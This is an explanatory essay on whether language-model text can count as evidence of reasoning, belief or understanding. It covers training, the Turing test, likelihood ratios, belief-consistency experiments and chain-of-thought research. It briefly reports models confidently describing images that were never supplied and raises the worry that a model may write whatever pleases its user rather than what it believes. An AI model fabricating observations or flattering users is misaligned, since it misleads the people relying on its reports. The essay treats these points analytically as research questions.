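# Can an AI System's Published Texts Serve as Evidence of Thought?

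## How a language model's text is made, and what makes it evidence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its output can include essays, conversations, mathematical proofs and written working. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether output can be evidence that a model reasoned, believed or understood anything. The dispute predates these programs. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of behaviour to answer whether machines can think, and in 1980 John Searle argued that no amount of successful behaviour could settle the question. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that current models can pass Turing's test, which makes the dispute less hypothetical than it was for Turing or Searle.

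On January 5, 2026, the AI company Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, and afterwards gave it a newsletter, Claude's Corner, for weekly essays. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and they can veto an essay but expect to do so rarely. A subscriber who opens one of these essays finds an orderly argument under a model's name and wants to know what it shows about the model.

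### How the essay came about

The essay begins with other people's writing. Developers collect websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one), strip out menus and boilerplate, and remove duplicates so that the model does not memorise repeated passages. During this first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how it turns input into output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, pretraining maximises the sum of

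log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

over all positions i in the text, where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens in view and Θ stands for the weights. The product is a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Further training turns the model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example prompts with suitable replies, which teaches it the format of conversation and can give it a persona, a character who appears as the speaker. People then rank alternative replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people preferred. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can replace the human raters, giving a reward of +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. The choices of developers and raters therefore partly shape the essay's voice, including its manners and its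 use of "I".

After training, the model is given a prompt. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software usually picks one by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole essay is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already written. In pretraining, the model predicted each token from the true preceding text, but now it uses its own output, so an odd draw in the second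 sentence becomes part of the input for every later draw.

The same prompt can thus lead to different essays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from medical images that they had not supplied. They repeated each question 200 times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random draws, and the diagnoses ranged from a normal finding to conditions that need urgent treatment. Changing the prompt adds more variation, since even reordering its words can alter an answer. Each post on Claude's Corner is therefore one of many that the model could have written, and Anthropic plans to vary the prompts, from almost no instruction to a context that holds earlier entries or news.

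Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system cannot have reasoned because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out later training, which optimises for things other than prediction, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Predicting the last line of a proof may well require some reasoning. Researchers cannot tell from the training objective whether a given model works the line out or reaches it another way, so they have to study the trained model.

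Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. It works through the problem step by step, with intermediate results, false starts and checks. The practice grew out of a prompting trick. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, often failed at mathematical word problems, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how adding "Let's think step by step" led it to write out the steps and then the right answer. Developers now train models to do this. A model produces the trace by the same draws as the rest of its output, then computes its answer from a context that includes the trace. Researchers have to test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

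### Part, effect or testimony

Someone who calls a model's text evidence of thought may mean any of three things, and they need different support.

The text may be part of the thinking. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper does some of the work there, and would probably lose track without it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook its owner reliably consults can serve as memory and should count as part of the owner's cognition. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the notebook with the external files that some AI systems keep. A model's own text could play a similar role, because every token goes back in as input. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to change the text and see whether the result changes.

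A reader may also infer thinking from the text as its cause, as a tracker infers a deer from a print. The text then need not be part of the thinking or mention thinking, so a terse, correct proof could serve as evidence. The inference is as strong as the case against other causes of the text.

Or the text may be testimony. Before retiring Opus 3, Anthropic held what it calls a retirement interview with the model, and the output included the words "I'm at peace with my own retirement". A reader who concludes that the model was at peace is relying on the model's report about itself, which is reasonable only if such reports track its states. Anthropic warns that the context of the interview can bias the answers, and Van Duijn and colleagues class such self-reports as weak evidence.

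Asadi and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models described the absent pictures, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time, and their reasoning traces were not noticeably different from traces written with a real image. Such a trace is false as testimony ("the scan shows a nodule") but informative as an effect, because it reveals how much a model can guess about a picture from the wording of a question. Whether the invented description also helps to produce the answer is less clear. GPT-5.1 scored worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess, which would be consistent with the description helping. But the instructions changed as well as the description, so the comparison cannot isolate the description's contribution.

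None of the three readings requires that a model feel anything. Cognition covers inferring, remembering, planning and holding beliefs, while consciousness is felt experience. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. They describe an inference as a movement from one belief to another, typically one that the first supports, as in "it rained last night, so the ground is wet". They suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate, with one thought bringing up the next without supporting it. Someone could accept or reject that view without taking a position on whether models have experiences. The "peace" in the interview, if read as a feeling, is a question of consciousness, and van Duijn and colleagues find no agreed way to measure consciousness inside a model.

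### Competence and performance

An essay is a performance, something a system did on one occasion, while competence is the underlying capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and Millière and Buckner apply it to models. They treat performance as at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further facts can overturn.

A system can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. Gibbons had a poor reputation as tool users because they ignored the tools that experimenters laid on the ground. Their hands suit swinging from branches and are bad at picking things off a flat surface. Asterisk recounts that the gibbons used the tools readily when researchers hung them up instead. A similar problem arises when language models take the false-belief test, a standard task from child psychology. Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone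 moves it to the green one while he is out, and the test-taker must say where he will look for it. A child may fail because the wording confuses her, and a base model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations may still show that it keeps track of Maxi's belief.

It is not always clear which failures are of this sort. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves to transfer a stack of N disks from one peg to another. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the breakdown to the requirement to print every move, which means printing 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 did very well when asked for a short program that prints the solution,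 though the comment notes that the trials were few. The original researchers had a good reply to the complaint about length. They answered that the breakdown starts at seven or eight disks, well within the length limits, and that with eight disks the first wrong move comes at around the 40th of 255. The models' success at writing the program does not settle much either, because the puzzle is a common exercise in programming courses and a model could have learned the solution from them.

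Success without the capacity is just as common. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof, was responding to the questioner's face and posture. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

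### The likelihood ratio

The horse's admirers were right that a horse able to add would tap out correct answers. They had not asked how often a horse unable to add would do the same. The likelihood ratio puts a number on that comparison:

likelihood ratio = P(text | hypothesis) ÷ P(text | rival)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. If the ratio is 1, the text favors neither hypothesis, however impressive it is. A reader also needs a prior, which is the probability she gave the hypothesis before seeing the text. When these probabilities are written as odds, the odds after seeing the text equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

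The subscriber's essay argues through several intermediate steps to a conclusion. Her hypothesis is that the model carried out a multi-step inference. The alternative is retrieval, in which the model reproduced, perhaps in new words, an argument it had stored in training. For simplicity, this example assumes that one of the two is true, and all its numbers are invented. She starts at 20% for inference, which is odds of 0.25. She thinks a text this good is 90% likely under inference and, because people have written so much on the subject, 60% likely under retrieval. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, so the odds of inference rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the probability rises to 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

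Now she adds a control, a condition that blocks the rival explanation but not the hypothesis. She has the model argue from premises that a friend made up last week, so that no stored argument leads to the right conclusion. A good text is still 90% likely under inference but only 2% likely under retrieval. This makes the likelihood ratio 45, the odds of inference 11.25 to 1, and the probability of inference about 92%.

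The text is no better the second time. Suppose she had done without the control and found an essay so good that inference was certain to yield it, 100% instead of 90%, with retrieval still at 60%. She would have reached only 29%. The control does most of the work, and it also brings readers with different priors closer together:

| Prior for inference | After the text alone (ratio 1.5) | After a text written under the control (ratio 45) |
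|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 70% |
| 20% | 27% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |

A poorly designed control weakens the evidence. If the invented premises are so strange that even a reasoning model would handle them correctly only 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 15, and the reader who began at 20% confidence ends at 79%.

Removing the image is a real control of this kind. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up to the work on missing images, describes it as a comparison between two responses to the same question, one with the image and one without. Across four models and six widely used tests, Asadi and colleagues found that models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, so a correct answer on these tests is only about 1.25 to 1.4 times as likely with the image as without it. Such a low ratio makes the scores weak evidence of visual understanding, which is how developers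 present them.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, ran a comparable check on Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers took this as a sign that it works somewhat as people do. On one standard learning task, other models without that training came comparably close to the human data when given only a description of the task's structure. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a system models the human mind, since a system nobody would call such a model is almost as likely to produce one. Da Pelo and colleagues add that this is to be expected because many different internal organisations can produce the same outputs. The extreme case is the philosophers' lookup-table machine, which has a stored reply for every possible conversation.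 For essays and proofs, where there is no image to remove, researchers try to rule out retrieval by testing for contamination, which means checking whether the question or a close variant was in the training data.

The subscriber cannot work out the lower number of the ratio from the text alone. She can estimate it from what she knows of the training data, or someone can test the model with new premises. Such tests are still possible with Opus 3, because Anthropic has kept it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. For most retired models, people have only a fixed archive of outputs and can no longer ask new questions.

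## The case for inferring thought from performance

People attribute thoughts to one another based on what they say and do. Defenders of performance as evidence therefore ask why a machine that performs as well should face a different standard. Some go further and hold that having a belief is just behaving in the right way. These claims are separate, since someone can accept performance as good evidence of thought and still believe that thought is more than performance.

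### Descartes and Turing

René Descartes proposed a language test in 1637 to show what machines could not do. In the passage, which *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge* reproduces, he imagined machines built to look like people and gave two ways to tell them from real people. He thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could not arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. His other test was versatility, since a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others. In a letter of 1646 he added that language is the only outward behaviour that shows an observer that a person's body contains a thinking soul. He counted the signs of deaf people as language. The words or signs had to fit the topic without merely expressing a passion, a condition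 he chose to exclude parrots but not the mad.

Descartes expected every machine to fail his test for thought. Current language models reply sensibly to most of what people type, so anyone who has accepted the test must now either grant that the models think or explain what was wrong with it.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that settling the question by the common meaning of its words would turn it into an opinion poll. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing replied to people who demanded certainty that, by their standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He allowed that this solipsism might be the most logical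 view, but noted that people avoid endless argument by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". They adopt it without inspecting one another's brains. According to his friend Robin Gandy, Turing meant the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda" for taking the intelligent behaviour of computers seriously.

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) restates the argument as a claim about what people can know. If nobody can tell two candidates apart, nobody has a non-arbitrary reason to grant a mind to one and deny it to the other. He does not think this proves that whatever passes the test has a mind. In his view, a critic who calls success a trick should name the better method that exposes it.

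Harnad also requires more than an evening's conversation. His candidate must be able to correspond with many people as a person would, for a lifetime if need be. His reason is that there are always more ways to reproduce a fragment of what people do, such as playing chess, than to reproduce all of it. In likelihood-ratio terms, a broad performance is less probable under the rival hypotheses than a narrow one. Harnad does not think text alone is broad enough, because people can also recognise and handle the things they write about. He also accepts Searle's argument against programs that only manipulate symbols.

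Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, separates the question of how to decide whether a computer thinks from the question of what thinking is. He says that, strictly speaking, the Turing test measures the use of language. Using language is evidence of understanding it, and understanding it is evidence of thinking. Either step can fail, so a reader should be less confident that a system thinks than that it is fluent. Rapaport answers the objection that a model fundamentally only strings words together by replying that a human brain likewise only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that those firings yield meaning.

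### Beliefs as a way to predict

People routinely explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, a practice the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, illustrates it with a person running towards a bus stop. An observer who assumes that the runner wants to catch the bus can predict, without knowing anything about muscles or nerves, that the runner may wave to the driver. The stance can also work for a language model. A user who decides that the model has confused two politicians with the same surname knows what correction to type. For some tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, physics works better.

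Van Dijk defends such attributions as useful, whether or not mental states are real properties of the system. Interpretationists make a bolder claim, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that such states best explain. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Its internal make-up does not matter directly. Beliefs and desires must be attributed together, because the same action can fit different combinations of them. A woman who takes an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may believe that it will stay fine and want to return the umbrella to a friend.

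One doubt about applying this to language models is that producing text hardly looks like action. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that much human action now takes place in text, and that a person who did nothing but type could still have beliefs and desires. They add that coding agents, which are models connected to software tools, now split a goal into parts, write and test a program, and revise the plan when it fails.

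Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the gravest threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A slight change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which leaves an interpreter with no single set of beliefs to attribute to it. A defender can say that each conversation produces a separate agent, but this raises the question of who holds the belief. Or she can say that a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied output. That defence weakens the case for reading the texts as evidence, because a model that writes whatever pleases its user may not write what it believes. They conclude that the issue is open and ask for experiments on how stable a model's behaviour is when the prompt changes.

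### The mental state as a hidden variable

In *Beyond computational equivalence*, the cognitive scientists Palminteri and Wu (2026) defend inferring consciousness from behaviour without reducing the mind to behaviour. They argue that finding in an AI system the computations that underlie human consciousness would be sufficient for counting it as conscious, but should not be necessary. Researchers would need an explicit theory of those computations and a system transparent enough to check for them, and they have neither for consciousness in language models.

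Nor did anyone discover the computations behind human thought by reading them off the brain. Psychologists observed choices, reaction times, eye movements and spoken reports, and they posited processes that would explain them. Behaviour is therefore what needs explaining, and the mental state is a hidden variable that scientists introduce to explain it. Palminteri and Wu call their rule the behavioural inference principle: attribute a process to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict what the system does. They write the inference as Bayes' rule:

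P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) ÷ P(B)

C is the process, B is the behaviour and P(C) is the prior. P(B) is the overall probability of the behaviour, with or without the process, so it includes the rival explanations. The subscriber's invented figures are a prior of 20% and a 90% chance of the behaviour if the process is present. When only people could converse fluently, she might have put the probability of fluent conversation without the process at 1%, which would have raised the probability of the process to 96%. If training on human writing makes fluent conversation 60% likely even without the process, the probability of the process is only 27%, the same as she reached for the essay.

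Palminteri and Wu accept that fluency has lost value as evidence. They think current models are very likely not conscious, even though the models behave in ways once seen only in conscious beings. Developers train models to show such behaviour, and a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Palminteri and Wu propose tests that can identify a particular process. They consider problem-solving that adapts across varied domains better evidence than the repetition of training material. They set aside the objection from Block's lookup-table machine because they consider the machine physically impossible.

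Their treatment of priors, however, weakens Turing's comparison with other people. They set the prior for consciousness in another human being at 1, so the formula returns 1 whatever the person does. If people really judge one another this way, their convention rests on the similarity between human beings and depends little on conversation. An investigator could therefore apply the same formula to a person and a machine and rightly demand far more evidence from the machine, as Palminteri and Wu do.

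Most of the argument carries over from consciousness to cognition, and Palminteri and Wu state the principle for cognitive processes in general. In some ways it fits cognition better, because a person may refuse to treat her own experience as just a theoretical assumption when she seems to encounter it directly, but few people feel that way about working memory. Researchers also agree more about what counts as a valid inference than about which behaviour marks consciousness. The low prior carries over less well. Palminteri and Wu justify it partly by the absence of any known conscious machine, whereas programs that derive theorems from axioms have existed since the 1950s.

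### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder ran the kind of stability experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein had called for. They asked whether an observer could predict a model's responses to further requests about a case from a single hidden number for that case, which they read as the model's degree of belief. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains.

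The medical cases were profiles of real people from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the person had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man without hypertension or diabetes. The social cases used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one of the other players would have seen, and the unknown was whether a named player was a werewolf. The scientific cases came from survey experiments, and the unknown was whether the average outcome was higher under condition A than under condition B.

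The researchers put 16 separate requests to the model about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was: as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model. The remaining twelve set the standard in three framings, at four levels each. The model had to act if the probability reached a stated threshold, or weigh a missed case against a false alarm at a stated ratio, or accept or decline a bet. A bet that gains r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when p × r is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness. That happens when p is greater than 1 ÷ (r + 1), so the framings can be matched exactly:

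| Stated threshold | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Gain on a bet that risks 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 points |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 points |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 points |

Someone who puts the probability at 15% and cares only about the average result should say yes in the bottom two rows and no in the top two, whatever the framing.

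Smolin and Wilder gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1 and assumed that the model's decisions depend on it as follows:

logit P(yes to request j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope βⱼ sets how sharply the answers to request j change as z rises. Together with αⱼ, it determines the tipping point, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, where logit(z) = −αⱼ ÷ βⱼ. Suppose the tipping point is 0.2. With a slope of 3, the model answers yes about 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 83% of the time when z is 0.3. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 40% and 57%, so knowing z does little to predict the answer. The researchers set the scale of z by assuming that the model's numerical estimates equal z on average. They also assume that the 16 responses are independent once z is fixed, so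 z has to account for any correlation among them.

The condition βⱼ > 0 makes the relation monotonic, so a higher z must make yes more likely for every request. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and a statistician could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices and assign one pattern to each. If a model regularly bet on kidney disease in exactly those patients it called unlikely to have it, an observer could learn to predict the model well, but the number she used would be a code and not a degree of belief. Decision theory justifies the restriction, because someone who prefers to screen ill people rather than healthy ones should become more willing to screen as illness becomes more probable.

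The researchers estimated α and β on some of the cases and tested the formula on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

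Smolin and Wilder then made the task harder. Instead of fitting separate values for each request, they used one α and one β throughout and put the threshold τ that the request implied directly into the formula:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They fitted this version on two framings and predicted the third, so it had to predict bets, for example, without having been fitted to any. They did the same with domains, and finally changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predicted ranking stayed nearly perfect and the formula still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those from the separate fits.

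The weaker models also showed the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Even the weaker models' answers tended to rise and fall with z, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

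### Does predicting a belief show one?

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model responds to each wording separately. If it did, its decisions about thresholds should reveal little about its bets. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that the model works like a simple risk formula. A formula that weighs age, blood pressure and diabetes, and compares the score with the stated threshold, would also give coherent answers to every screening request, but few people would say that it believes anything. And z might measure how ill a patient seems from the written description, rather than anything about the model.

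Smolin and Wilder's branching test bears on that second possibility. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about a case five times, without asking for a number. They then drew five separate probability estimates after each reasoning text, which over 30 cases gave 750 estimates per model in each domain. All 25 estimates for a case rest on the same facts, so a systematic difference between the five groups must come from the reasoning. Differences between the groups typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case.

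In a larger version, the researchers drew 20 reasoning texts per case and gave the model all 16 requests after each one. Answers that followed the same text generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different texts about the same case, and sometimes much better. A fixed score for the patient could not produce this advantage, so in these two models z also tracks something that varies with the reasoning. Answers that followed different texts still predicted one another to some extent, as expected, since the weights and the facts were the same. But the part that varies may be in the text itself. If the text describes a player as suspicious, the model can take that verdict from the text for every later answer.

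Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that these are evidence of belief. An interpretationist would ask what the sceptic thinks is missing. People know that a doctor believes her patient is probably ill from what she says, which tests she orders, how she would bet, and how these fit together. If the same pattern is enough for the doctor but not for the model, the sceptic has to explain the difference. Ned Block and others offer an explanation, since they hold that having a belief depends on the inner process. The dispute is therefore about what a belief is, and more predictions of this kind would not settle it.

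Interpretationism requires both beliefs and desires, but the experiment tested only beliefs. Most of the decision requests stated the threshold, the costs or the payoffs, so the researchers supplied the goals. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar worry about coding agents, whose goals come from the user's prompt. Their version of interpretationism also requires beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of the behaviour. For kidney screening, a short risk formula might explain a model's decisions just as well. It is hard to imagine a comparably short formula for detecting a werewolf from a transcript of accusations and excuses, so the case for attributing beliefs is stronger there.

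### From designed questions to existing texts

Smolin and Wilder got their result by collecting about 8,000 responses from each model in each domain, varying the wording and the stakes while keeping the facts of the case the same. An archived essay usually treats its subject once, in answer to one prompt, and seldom ends in a decision that a reader could compare with the stated opinion. Van Dijk warns that one output on one test item is a poor guide to a model's capacities, and recommends repeating and paraphrasing the item. The branching test suggests how much a single text can mislead. If half the variation in a model's estimates comes from the particular reasoning that preceded them, a published estimate partly reflects one run that could have gone differently.

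A reader of an archive could still use this method. She could read half of the essays, identify the position the model seems to hold on some recurring question, write down what she expects the other half to contain, and then read it. Accurate predictions would be evidence against the view that each text is unrelated to the rest. They would be weaker evidence if the model could see its earlier essays while writing, as Anthropic plans for some of Claude Opus 3's posts, because it could have repeated its earlier position. Conversation logs would be more useful than essays because different users often ask the same question in different words, and some ask for decisions. The logs also contain replies to what someone else chose to say, and Descartes and Turing both based their tests on replies.

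One of Smolin and Wilder's findings is more encouraging for her. With the best models, a single numerical estimate recovered over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other responses. An explicit estimate in a strong model's text may therefore be a good guide to what the model would have decided. But the researchers had requested these estimates, in three domains, and single estimates from weaker models were much less informative. Smolin and Wilder also do not think early language models are necessarily worth describing as believers.

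Historians attribute beliefs to dead authors from much sparser records, but they are already certain that the author had beliefs and only have to work out which ones. A reader of a model's archive has to establish from the same texts both whether the model has beliefs and what they are. Before reading Opus 3's essays as statements of belief, someone could still give the model the 16 requests and check how well its stated estimates predict its decisions.

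## The case for treating written text as part of the thinking

In Smolin and Wilder's branching test, a model's later answers depended partly on the reasoning text it had just written. Some researchers make the stronger claim that certain outputs are steps in the thinking as well as signs of it. If they are right, a reader of such output is seeing part of that thinking, though perhaps only a small part.

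### Why a model gains from writing things down

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, passes every token through the same number of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for this token or earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of operations can be when each needs the result of the one before, however hard the question is. A long prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but not in a longer chain. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes input to the next pass, which can build on that result.

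A model that writes out its working for 47 × 36 might produce 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. In the last step it only has to add, because attention brings forward information from the positions of "1,410" and "282". Without the written steps, the model would have to do both the multiplications and the addition in the passes that produce the answer. Many current models can probably do this for a product this small, but they are less likely to manage it with longer numbers.

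An experimenter can check whether the model uses the 282 by changing it to 292 and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 1,702, the model read the number back. If it stays at 1,692, the model reached the answer some other way. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model that they had fine-tuned on multiplication. The model was almost always right when it wrote out its working, but when it had to answer at once, it began to struggle with products of two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

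One of their examples is 8,493 × 7. Three sevens are 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. Nine sevens are 63, and the carry makes 65, which puts a 5 in the tens place. The researchers changed the carry to 4, which makes 67, and the model went on to write 59,471 instead of the correct 59,451.

Some interventions failed, and in multiplication the most common reason was a shortcut. In one problem that included 7,967 × 1,000, changing a carry altered the next written digit but not the product, apparently because the model had copied 7,967. So a number in the working can look necessary and have no effect on the result. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on worked examples with the words removed, leaving only numbers and symbols, and this barely reduced accuracy. For this kind of problem, the small model relied on the intermediate results rather than the prose around them.

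### What transformers can compute with and without written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. They express that number as t(n), where n is the length of the problem. Part of their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME′(t(n)² + n²)

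CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). TIME′ is defined the same way but ignores logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The right half limits how much more the transformer can do with those tokens.

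| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve by doing many things at once |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a map of one-way streets has a route between two given points |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, meaning a device that updates one of a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol |
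| A polynomial number, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row comes from earlier work. The claims about what a transformer cannot do rest on conjectures that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved. The analysis also assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the total text length. The claims about what written steps make possible also assume an idealised transformer, whose attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. In this transformer, a token cannot attend to itself, and the layers rescale their inputs in a slightly generalised way.

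*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves something similar about school mathematics. Its tasks were evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number, which keeps the set of possible values finite. Suppose a transformer's number of layers is fixed and its width grows only polynomially with the length of the problem. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, as most theorists think, then there is some length of expression that no such transformer can evaluate if it has to answer at once. Yet a transformer with five layers and a constant width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes one simplification at a time. The paper attributes this to "effective depth", which grows with the length of the working because each written result passes through all the layers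 again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also finds a large gain from written steps, for models whose internal numbers have constant precision.

These results are about what some setting of the weights could do as problems grow without limit. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, although Feng and colleagues did train transformers that learned step-by-step solutions and extended them to longer problems. They also don't show that the working in any particular archived proof was necessary. They do show that written steps can be more than decoration, because on a long enough problem of the right kind, a model that reliably computes the answer must do some of the computation through its own text.

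Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what has been found so far. A single pass through a model has a fixed depth and cannot keep going until it finds something, so they recommend that researchers evaluate reasoning through the intermediate steps a model writes. This makes the text central almost by definition, but the definition is narrower than ordinary usage, which also counts inferences made without a search. Someone who hears that every guest left by nine, and that Ana was a guest, can infer directly that Ana left by nine.

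### Dots in place of words

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) is awkward for the view that a model's reasoning depends on the meaning of the words it writes. It describes a small four-layer transformer trained to answer after a row of meaningless dots. The task was to decide whether a list contains three strings of digits that add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3) qualify because both columns add up to 10. The model failed when it had to answer immediately and reached 100% accuracy with the dots.

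A dot has no content, but it gives the model's layers another position at which to compute. One position can add the first two items, another can add the first and third, and a later layer can check for an item that cancels one of the sums. The model learned to do this only when its training included worked solutions that broke the problem into independent pieces, and not from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Filler did not help commercial models of the period, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, on common tests.

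Some newer models do benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler between the question and the answer for two large models with public weights. On chains of simple equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks. DeepSeek V3 went from 21% to 24% when adding two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Kimi K2.5, a model trained for reasoning, also did better on the equations when it wrote the filler itself.

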